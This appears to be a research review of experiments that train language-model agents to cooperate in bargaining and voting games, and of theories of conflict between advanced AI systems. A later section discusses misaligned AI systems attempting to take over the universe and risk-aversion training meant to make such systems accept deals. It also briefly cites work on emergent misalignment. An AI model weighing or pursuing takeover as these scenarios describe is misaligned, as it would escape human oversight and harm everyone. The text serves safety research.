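Agents trained to cooperate have sometimes kept cooperating in new games and under new framings. In the largest effect so far, agents trained on a voting game completed trades in a simulated economy over four times as often as untrained agents did. But all the trained agents had received the same training, so the result doesn't show how they would do with agents who hadn't. In other experiments, training on one game didn't carry over to another or made agents worse at it. Most of this work also measures willingness to cooperate more than skill at finding a deal.

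### The same payoffs in different words

Some language models play very differently when a game's wording changes, even if the payoffs stay the same. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, the larger models always cooperated with their copies when they had to answer without reasoning first. They still did so after the researchers removed the game's name and rescaled the payoffs, but the effect disappeared when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". In 48 randomly generated games with neutral labels, no model cooperated consistently in any dilemma.

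*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* found that multiplying every payoff by the same amount changed how often some models cooperated, even though this leaves the game formally unchanged. Training could therefore raise cooperation just by strengthening a model's reaction to particular words or numbers, and a test that reused them wouldn't reveal this.

### Moral rewards in small games

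Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a small Gemma model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with two kinds of moral reward. One penalised the model for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated. The other, a utilitarian reward, was the sum of both players' points. They then tested the model in four other games with two moves per player.

The payoffs used earlier are 3 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector with 0 for its partner. If the partner cooperates, the utilitarian reward is 6 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the partner defects, it is 5 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases, so a model can collect the full reward without using the payoffs.

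In one test game, defecting gave both players a higher payoff, but the utilitarian model cooperated anyway. Swapping the labels of the two moves also changed its behaviour, so it had probably learned in part to prefer a label. A negotiator with the same fault would make concessions whether or not they helped anyone.

An and Du (2025) objected in *MoralReason* that the long training and the similarity between the training and test games made it hard to prove that the model had generalised. They trained Qwen3-4B on written moral dilemmas instead, and its choices on unseen dilemmas shifted towards the moral theory it had been trained on. But the unseen dilemmas came from the same collection and had the same two-option format, so this test was also fairly similar to the training.

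Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, trained three bigger models on the prisoner's dilemma. Some models earned a moral reward for their moves and others for their stated reasoning. Singh then tested them on 30 short stories about matters such as corruption and whistleblowing. Each story offered four choices, scored from 0 to 1 for harm, deception and similar faults, with lower scores being better.

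| Model | Untrained | Moral reward for moves | Moral reward for reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.048 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.050 | 0.072 | 0.067 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.086 | 0.065 | 0.072 |

Rewarding reasoning gave the lowest scores only for the 27B model, although Singh writes that it did so across models. The 9B model got worse with either reward. With 30 stories, most of these differences could be due to chance. On a separate test of moral judgement, both rewards lowered the 27B model's accuracy from 78.0% to 66.5%.

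### Public goods games

The choice of training game may explain some of these weak results. *Pedagogical Games* (2026) reports that training models with moral rewards in purely numerical games, with no moral language, cut their harmful actions by up to 35% in interactive environments with unrelated content. The typical reduction was presumably smaller.

The benefit carried over only under two conditions:

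- **The game.** Training worked on repeated public goods games, in which each player decides how much to put into a pot that grows and is then shared by everyone. It failed on games in which two players respond to each other's moves.
- **The difficulty.** The complexity of the game had to suit the model's ability. When it didn't, the training failed to carry over.

A possible reason for the first condition is that a model can do well in a two-player game by learning a reply to the partner's last move. In a larger group there is no single partner to answer, so the model may have to learn something about how its choices affect everyone. This is speculation, but it fits the experiments by Tennant and colleagues and by Singh, which all used a two-player game. Harmful actions also differ from bargaining, so a model that does less harm might still hold out for too much in a sale.

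Practice with public goods games can also backfire. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), agents played a series of progressively harder games before a public goods game in which players could punish each other, and this preparation lowered their payoffs by 27.4%. An earlier stage used the same game without punishment. Four players each had 20 tokens, and the program multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so contributing a token returned 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor. Each agent was told to maximise its own score, so the agents may simply have learned from the preparation to keep their tokens.

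### One trained voice in a team of five

In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on cooperative arguments instead of rewards and tested whether it could win over untrained teammates. They used the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. In each round, team members take turns recommending a colour and giving their reasons, then choose the team's colour by majority vote.

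| Choices | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Both teams choose black (cooperate) | 3 each |
| Both teams choose red (defect) | −3 each |
| One chooses red, the other black | 6 for red, −6 for black |

There are ten rounds. The fifth counts three times as much as a normal round, the eighth five times and the tenth ten times. Two teams that always cooperate score a combined 150.

Hsing and colleagues had a stronger model, Kimi-K2, write the examples for Qwen3-14B to imitate. They told Kimi-K2 to respond to its teammates' points, argue from the welfare of both teams and always end with a vote to cooperate, even if the other team had exploited it. A filter then removed any reasoning that favoured retaliation or was based only on results. The training data therefore contained only unconditional cooperation. Similarly, Sadab and colleagues' persuasion dialogues contained almost no refusals.

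The training examples came from five stories, including a pandemic and a climate crisis. The tests used three new framings: a trade war, two engineering teams sharing computer chips, and an abstract version with no story. Training one member of a five-member team raised cooperation in these framings from 24.8% to 62.2%, and training all five raised it to 95.6%.

The average combines framings with very different results. In separate sets of five runs, one trained member raised cooperation from 38% to 80% in the chip-sharing story but only from 32% to 36% in the trade war. Qwen3-14B also had a lot of room to improve, since Hsing and colleagues chose it because it was the least cooperative of seven models in a preliminary comparison.

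A single trained Qwen also raised cooperation among models from other families. Cooperation among untrained copies of Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 65% to 92%, while gains with Mistral's 24B model were smaller and less consistent. A strong enough model could raise cooperation more than the trained Qwen with just a prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so when told to care about everyone's welfare, but Kimi-K2 with the same kind of prompt raised cooperation less.

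Cooperation in this game isn't necessarily good bargaining. Whatever the other team does, choosing black instead of red raises the combined score by 6 points but lowers the team's own score by 3. In the trade-war and chip-sharing stories, agents are briefed to maximise the total for both sides, so cooperating follows their instructions. A team protecting its own interests would need to know whether the other side would reciprocate. According to the appendix, the opponent in the main experiments always defected. If so, every vote to cooperate gave away 3 points for nothing in return, which is accommodating behaviour in a negotiator.

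### Removing the arguments

To test whether the arguments mattered, Hsing and colleagues let the trained members vote and state a recommendation, such as "I vote black", but not give reasons for it.

| Trained members in the team | One | Two | Three | Four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperation with arguments | 62% | 82% | 89% | 98% |
| Cooperation without arguments | 38% | 44% | 50% | 50% |
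| Combined score without arguments | −31 | −13 | 0 | 0 |

Hsing and colleagues conclude that persuasion drives the effect. But three trained members are a majority of the team, so if they all kept voting to cooperate, their team would cooperate in every round without persuading anyone. So either silencing the trained members changed their own votes, or the 50% figure is an average over both teams.

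The combined score of exactly zero supports the second explanation, because when one team chooses black and the other red, they score −6 and 6. If so, the silenced agents' team may have kept cooperating throughout, and the lower cooperation rate would be weak evidence about persuasion. The same doubt applies to the result for a single trained member, which would otherwise be the best evidence of persuasion because one member can't outvote four.

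Changes in individual votes are more direct evidence. In teams with one trained member, untrained teammates switched towards cooperation 61 times and away from it 28 times after hearing the trained member's argument. So the arguments probably helped, although almost a third of the switches were away from cooperation.

Some cooperation also continued after Hsing and colleagues replaced one trained member of a team that had settled into cooperating, though the rate fell from 92.6% to 64.3%. The new members could still see the results of earlier rounds, so they may have been following the team's record. Hsing and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from a lasting change of mind.

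### From voting to trading

Hsing and colleagues then put the trained model into Sugarscape, a simulated world that is closer to real bargaining. A hundred agents move around a grid gathering sugar and spice, and they die if they run out of either. Half use up sugar quickly and the other half use up spice quickly, so many pairs can gain by trading. When two agents meet, they chat and exchange offers, and either can walk away. If they agree, each decides whether to hand over what it promised.

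One population consisted of trained agents and the other of untrained agents. Both had the same prompt, with instructions to get as rich as possible, drive hard bargains and treat naive people as opportunities.

| | Untrained | Trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encounters that ended in a completed trade | 21.6% | 91.5% |
| Deaths from old age rather than starvation | 13% | 85% |
| Average lifespan, in time steps | 44.3 | 72.4 |
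| Average wealth at death | 47.5 | 144.6 |

These are large effects from training on a game with no goods, prices or private offers. The training could also withstand a hostile prompt. However, the trade rate doesn't distinguish failures caused by deadlock from those where one agent agreed to a deal and then broke its promise.

Each of the 100 agents in the trained population dealt only with copies of itself. That is the easiest setting for an agent that has learned to cooperate whatever the other side does. The agents that Piche and colleagues trained on summed rewards also did very well with each other, but a greedy partner could exploit them. Hsing and colleagues didn't test a few trained agents among untrained exploiters, which would have shown whether the trained agents' wealth depended on having trustworthy neighbours.

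Hsing and colleagues mixed trained agents with untrained ones that had a neutral prompt. Between 76% and 83% of encounters between the two kinds led to a trade, compared with about 35% in a population with no trained agents. But the trained agents in this test also had an altruistic prompt, which told them to accept bad deals to save a starving partner. The higher trade rate may be due as much to the prompt as to the training, and some of those trades may have been gifts. They don't report how the gains were divided.

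Cooperation hardly spread among the untrained agents. When 40% of the population was trained, untrained agents completed 30.2% of their trades with each other, slightly less than with no trained agents. At 50%, the figure was 38.2%, although it rose to 55.3% late in the simulation. An argument in the Red-Black Game reaches the whole team at once, whereas a trader in Sugarscape talks to one partner at a time.

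### Explanations for the transfer

Training in one game could carry over to another because the model has become more cooperative in general, learned a style of argument, taken on the character of the model it imitated, or just become better at following a game's rules. These explanations predict different results in negotiation. General cooperativeness should affect an agent's offers even when it says very little, while a style of argument may help only if the partner listens. Better rule-following would raise deal rates for a model that had trouble with the rules, but do little for one that already followed them well.

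Hsing and colleagues ran useful controls in the Red-Black Game, but none of them in Sugarscape, where the result most needs explaining.

| Control | What it separates | Result in the Red-Black Game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the arguments | Disposition from argument | Cooperation fell, but the figures are ambiguous |
| Have the same teacher argue for defection | The teacher's general character from the message | Cooperation fell from 62% to 13% |
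| Train on unrelated reasoning | Better reasoning or rule-following from the message | 41% with one trained member, 31% with five |

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a way of reasoning can carry over to new games. It studied models that cooperate less when they can see more of a game's history. *COOPSHIFT*, by Liu and colleagues, found that ordinary post-training makes this tendency worse. Liu, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on selected examples of reasoning about long-term results in a public goods game. With 80 past rounds visible, cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in that game and three others. The cooperative moves had different labels in the other games, so the model hadn't just memorised a label.

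Liu, Li and colleagues selected the examples by their reasoning, not by the move chosen, but 98% of the selected examples ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned to cooperate from the moves as much as from the reasoning. Training a second model on cooperative moves paired with short-sighted reasoning would help show how much each contributed.

The teacher's character is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Hsing and colleagues had Kimi-K2 argue for defection, the model trained on those arguments spread defection among its teammates, so Kimi-K2's general manner isn't enough to produce cooperation. But the cooperative examples could have taught Qwen to play a kind and principled character, which it kept playing in Sugarscape despite the prompt.

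Researchers could look for such a character inside the model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined models that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. It identified internal features that contributed to the misalignment and became less active when the models were retrained on correct code. A similar feature that became active in both the Red-Black Game and Sugarscape would support the persona explanation. The only comparable evidence on cooperation comes from Llama-3-8B with no further training. The neutral-label researchers found an internal direction in that model that controlled its choice in the prisoner's dilemma and had the same effect in some other games, but not all.

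The remaining possible explanation is better rule-following. Hsing and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on about 10,600 examples of unrelated reasoning. Five of these agents together cooperated only 31% of the time, so the content of the cooperative examples clearly mattered. But cooperation was 41% when one such agent played with four untrained teammates, up from about 25%. If that isn't chance, general fine-tuning accounts for over a third of the gain from one cooperative agent.

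Rule-following may matter more in Sugarscape, where agents have to write offers in a set format and keep track of two goods. Untrained agents completed only about 35% of trades even with the neutral prompt, so the prompt to exploit others can't fully explain the untrained population's failures. Singh's experiments used a random-reward control to study resistance to manipulative prompts, not transfer between games. Running Sugarscape with the agents trained on unrelated reasoning would be a simple way to find out how much of the rise from 21.6% to 91.5% came from learning to cooperate.

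## What the games show about conflict between advanced AI systems

Some researchers care about bargaining because they fear destructive conflict between future AI systems far more capable than today's. Political scientists and economists have long studied why parties fight, or fail to trade, when both would do better with a deal. Their theories help identify which causes of conflict the negotiation games contain.

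The games usually contain private information, which is one major cause of conflict. They mostly leave out costly fighting, broken promises and shifts in power, so success in them is weak evidence about how advanced systems would handle a serious conflict. In the closest test of whether a disposition learned at low stakes survives at very high stakes, it survived only partly.

### Why rational parties fight

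In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational states fight when war is costly and they should therefore be able to find a settlement that both prefer. Suppose the stronger side has a 60% chance of winning the whole prize, and fighting costs each side 10% of the prize's value. Fighting is then worth 60 − 10 = 50% of the prize to the stronger side and 40 − 10 = 30% to the weaker one. Every split that gives the stronger side between 50% and 70% leaves both better off than war.

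This range is the zone of possible agreement, and its width equals the two sides' combined costs of fighting. A more destructive war therefore leaves more room for a deal. The argument assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that they can divide the prize. Fearon thinks indivisible prizes rarely prevent a deal, because the parties can add side payments or draw lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts.

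Private information can still prevent a deal. If the weaker side wrongly puts its chance of winning at 65%, it will hold out for 55% of the prize while the stronger side holds out for 50%.

War can also happen when both sides agree on who would win. Suppose the stronger side thinks there is a 60% chance that fighting would cost its rival 30% of the prize, and a 40% chance that it would cost only 10%. It can demand 70% of the prize without risking war. If it demands 90%, a rival with high costs will give in and a rival with low costs will fight. If the stronger side expects war to leave it with 50%, the larger demand is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74% on average. This is more than the safe 70%, so a rational party makes the larger demand and accepts a 40% risk of war.

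The rival could say that its costs are low, but it would say so even if they were high. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. A state can make its warning more believable by mobilising troops, but that itself creates a risk of war.

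Fearon's other main explanation is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side would later gain by breaking it. Suppose the stronger side expects its chance of winning to fall from 60% to 20%. After that, its rival could push its share down to about 10% of the prize. The rival may promise it 55% forever, but nothing would enforce that promise once the balance has shifted. Fighting now is worth 50% of the prize to the stronger side, so it may attack unless the rival can compensate it in advance.

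### Commitments and preferences

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* applies this account to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, and adds further causes of conflict. One is miscoordination. Two systems may each commit to accepting only certain settlements and punishing a refusal, without knowing the other's commitments. If their demands are incompatible, both carry out the punishment. Neither better information about military strength nor a greater ability to keep promises would prevent this.

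Another cause of conflict is what Clifton calls conflict-prone preferences, such as spite or a taste for risk, which shrink the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. The table shows by how much, using the reward from Liao and colleagues, own score + λ × partner's score, for both sides in the 60% example.

| Weight on the other side's result (λ) | Stronger side's share in deals that both prefer to war |
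| --- | --- |
| −1 | None (at 60%, both are indifferent) |
| −0.5 | 57% to 63% |
| 0 | 50% to 70% |
| 0.5 | 30% to 90% |

Training that rewards a model for beating its opponent gives the opponent's payoff a weight of λ = −1, and Clifton warns that it could select for spite. A positive weight widens the range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting, which is the best theoretical reason to think training on joint gains could reduce conflict. But it also makes an agent easier to exploit. At λ = 0.5, the weaker side would accept just over 10% of the prize, even though fighting would be worth 30% to its owner.

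### Deadlock that better tactics can't remove

Even an ordinary sale can involve unavoidable deadlock. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) considers a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an item. The two values are drawn independently from overlapping ranges, and every value in each range is possible. Both traders are risk-neutral, caring only about their average gain, and either can refuse to take part.

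Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and seller each know only their own valuation of an item, and either valuation could be higher, no rules for voluntary bargaining can guarantee a sale exactly when the buyer values the item more, unless an outsider subsidises the trade. They assumed that both traders pursue their own gain as well as they can under the rules.

For example, suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100. Under the best possible rules, a sale happens only if the buyer's value is at least $25 above the seller's. This prevents about 44% of the sales that would have benefited both sides, but loses only about 16% of the available surplus because those sales are the least valuable.

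In one game, a buyer and a seller play a single round under the rule that Miceli-Barone and colleagues used for grocery sales. Both make offers simultaneously, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer offers at least as much as the seller asks. In equilibrium, a seller who values the item at $60 asks for $65, and a buyer who values it at $70 offers $55. They miss a deal worth $10 because the seller asked for more than its true value and the buyer offered less, each to get better terms.

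In the grocery sales, untrained models closed nearly every deal. This is consistent with the theorem, because the buyer's maximum price was always above the seller's minimum. When some pairs have no possible deal, models can exceed the theoretical limit if they exploit their private information less than the theory assumes. More capable models might exploit it better and deadlock more often.

So no negotiating style can remove all deadlock between risk-neutral traders who each pursue their own gain. Changing what the traders want can remove more of it. Two agents that always stated their true values would trade at $65 in the example, although a self-interested seller could take advantage of an honest buyer. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that removing all deadlock also becomes possible if the traders are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth has a large enough effect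 on what they will pay.

### Disagreement over what is fair

Two cooperative agents can still fail to reach a deal because they apply different standards of fairness. Suppose they can choose between a deal worth 10 points to one and 4 to the other, and a deal worth 6 to each. An agent that maximises the total will insist on the first and one that prioritises equality will insist on the second, so both get nothing unless one gives way.

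Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) tested this with small learning agents in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. Two of their games were social dilemmas with one obvious way to cooperate. The other two had several efficient outcomes that favoured different players. In one of these, players moved around a grid and could collect some coins only by arriving together, and the split that maximised the total payoff benefited one player more.

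The researchers compared agents trained together with agents trained separately. In the dilemmas, the separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the other two games, separately trained partners that followed the same idea of fairness did somewhat worse than agents trained together, and those that followed different ideas did much worse. In the coin game, some agents also treated a partner's attempt at fairness as selfishness and punished it, so a well-meant norm can cause escalation.

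Stastny and colleagues then gave agents a set of acceptable norms. If an agent found its partner following a different norm, it picked again from its own set before considering punishment. In the simpler game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no norm in common. But a flexible agent always ended up with its partner's preferred norm if the partner accepted only one. The flexibility that prevents deadlock also makes an agent exploitable, a trade-off Stastny and colleagues consider fundamental.

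These agents weren't language models, and they knew each other's rewards exactly. Language models can discuss what is fair, and models from different developers already agree on most deals in simple bargaining. They may share norms because they learned from similar text. Self-play can't test whether they do, since two copies of a model start with the same norms.

### What the games leave out

| Cause of conflict | Presence in the negotiation games |
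| --- | --- |
| Private information | Common, since price limits and point values are usually secret |
| Costly fighting | Rare, since no deal usually means zero for both sides |
| Broken promises | Rare, since a program usually carries out the agreement |
| Shifts in power | Absent from the haggling and division games |
| Incompatible commitments | Mostly absent, since players can repeat a demand but can't bind themselves to it |
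| Different ideas of fairness | Possible, but hidden when a model plays its own copy |

In most of the games, agents that fail to reach a deal lose at most a gain on some groceries or hats worth a few points. In the war example where one side has a 60% chance of winning, a failed negotiation destroys a fifth of the prize. Some researchers subtracted points from agents that reached no deal, but this penalty still gives the agents no practice with threats.

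A few simulations include fighting. Payne's simulated nuclear crises had plenty of escalation but no negotiated settlement. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) put models in a repeated security dilemma, where each side's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. Early wars were common, and adding a third player raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points. Nearly all the training experiments involve two parties, so they provide little evidence about this added risk. Neither study trained its models to bargain, so neither can show whether conciliatory training would have prevented any wars.

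### Would a conciliatory disposition last?

A secret price limit creates the same incentive to bluff as a secret willingness to fight, so an agent that learns in bargaining games to look for a deal without demanding too much might do the same in a crisis. But it may have learned something narrower. What agents learn in one game has carried over inconsistently to others, and one model trained to raise the players' combined score kept cooperating in a game where that hurt both players.

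*The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues more broadly that small differences in AI systems' character could have very large effects. It defines character as a set of stable dispositions that shape how an agent handles ethically significant situations. MacAskill and Davidson think the effects could be this large because they expect AI systems to advise leaders, run organisations and sometimes make decisions like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm.

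They also describe how character could address Fearon's causes directly. Suppose one country is six months ahead in AI and its rival fears an attempt to overthrow its government. If both countries' systems follow a jointly negotiated constitution that each side can verify, the rival knows what the leading country's AI will refuse to do. The verified character would give the rival both information and a commitment. A high deal rate in a game provides neither, because the rival also needs to know that the same disposition will persist in a crisis.

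Later training could remove a conciliatory habit. Bergemann and colleagues saw a second stage of training undo most of what their models had learned from imitation, even though both stages used the same price game. MacAskill and Davidson respond to the general worry that later training will erase early choices. They argue that these choices can persist because they shape what the public expects, what data companies collect and how one generation of AI helps to build the next. This is plausible for a character that a company deliberately maintains, but much less so for a habit from one round of fine-tuning that nobody tries to preserve.

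Competition is the objection MacAskill and Davidson take most seriously. Companies may have to build whatever their customers or governments want, and users can override a model's character with instructions or further training. MacAskill and Davidson reply that these pressures leave some freedom, because only a few companies may lead the field and markets don't directly shape behaviour in rare events such as constitutional crises.

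That answer works better for crises than for haggling. Buying and selling will be common, and against an unfamiliar seller, a buyer trained to maximize its own gains earned more than twice as much as strong untrained models did. Companies will have a reason to choose agents like that. Companies may have more freedom over how a model responds to threats, which the games measure least.

New capabilities could also make today's results irrelevant. Clifton suggests that AGIs might give rivals copies of themselves to inspect, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Such methods could solve the problems of private information and commitment far better than conciliatory bargaining.

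Clifton nevertheless gives several reasons to expect conflict. Early systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can make themselves transparent, or they may not stop to do so because they could fall behind. For very complex systems, the facts that determine their willingness to fight may be too hard to compute or verify. A better ability to commit could also increase conflict by encouraging more threats. Clifton lists surrogate goals among the possible remedies. If Clifton is right, bargaining dispositions matter most in the early period, when AI systems will also be most like current ones.

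### From $100 to astronomical stakes

One experiment has tested the gap in stakes, though for risk aversion rather than bargaining. It follows a proposal in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) for making deals with misaligned AI systems, which have goals their developers didn't intend.

Suppose such a system thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it is risk-neutral, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep the peace. The proposal is to train AI systems to value each extra dollar less than the one before, for example with the utility function

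u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the system's wealth in dollars. Utility can never exceed 1 under this formula, so a takeover attempt with a 50% chance of success is worth at most 0.5 on average. If the system thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will keep their promise, an offer of about $394 is enough. In Fearon's terms, risk aversion has made the range of acceptable deals enormous. The method fails if the system is more confident of winning than of being paid, as an extremely powerful one might be.

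Developers can't safely or cheaply train a system by offering it astronomical prizes, so its caution would have to carry over from small gambles. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then tested it on prizes many orders of magnitude larger, with a note explaining that the sums stood for real resources. The table shows how often it chose the safer option, labelled "Cooperate", at astronomical stakes.

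| Method | Safer choices |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 2% |
| Fine-tuning on worked examples | About 70% |
| The same, with some questions where the best options tie | About 70% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |

The effect is large across 98 orders of magnitude, and the researchers found similar effects in models of other sizes and families. But it is far from a safeguard. Even the best versions rejected the safer option about three times in ten, so an AI system that faced the choice repeatedly would soon take the gamble.

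The test is easier than the real problem because nothing was at stake for the model, even as the sums in the questions grew. There was also no other party to make an offer, bluff or break a promise, and "cooperate" was only a label for a kind of gamble. In one question with smaller sums, the model had $70,000 and chose between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000, which counted as cooperating, and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. It would lose its $70,000 if the gamble failed.

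In a follow-up, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to make the same preference part of a model's character. They wrote descriptions such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and trained four models to behave as if the description were always in their prompt. The training used open-ended decisions and excluded the numbered-gamble format used in the test.

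When the researchers changed the format, for instance by making the model act through a software tool, the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time. Models trained directly on the original format did so 46% to 57% of the time. The Qwen comparison makes character training look better than it is, because the researchers picked the best of twelve character-trained versions of each model. With two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better, and the larger character-trained Gemma was too cautious in every close decision.

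This is some support for MacAskill and Davidson's view that a general character can carry over to unfamiliar situations. But as a side effect of the training, all four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, which could matter for conflict. Reciprocity depends on giving something up now for better treatment later, so a model that is safer with gambles might be worse at keeping the peace with a rival it will meet again. Dhoot and colleagues didn't test their models in repeated games.
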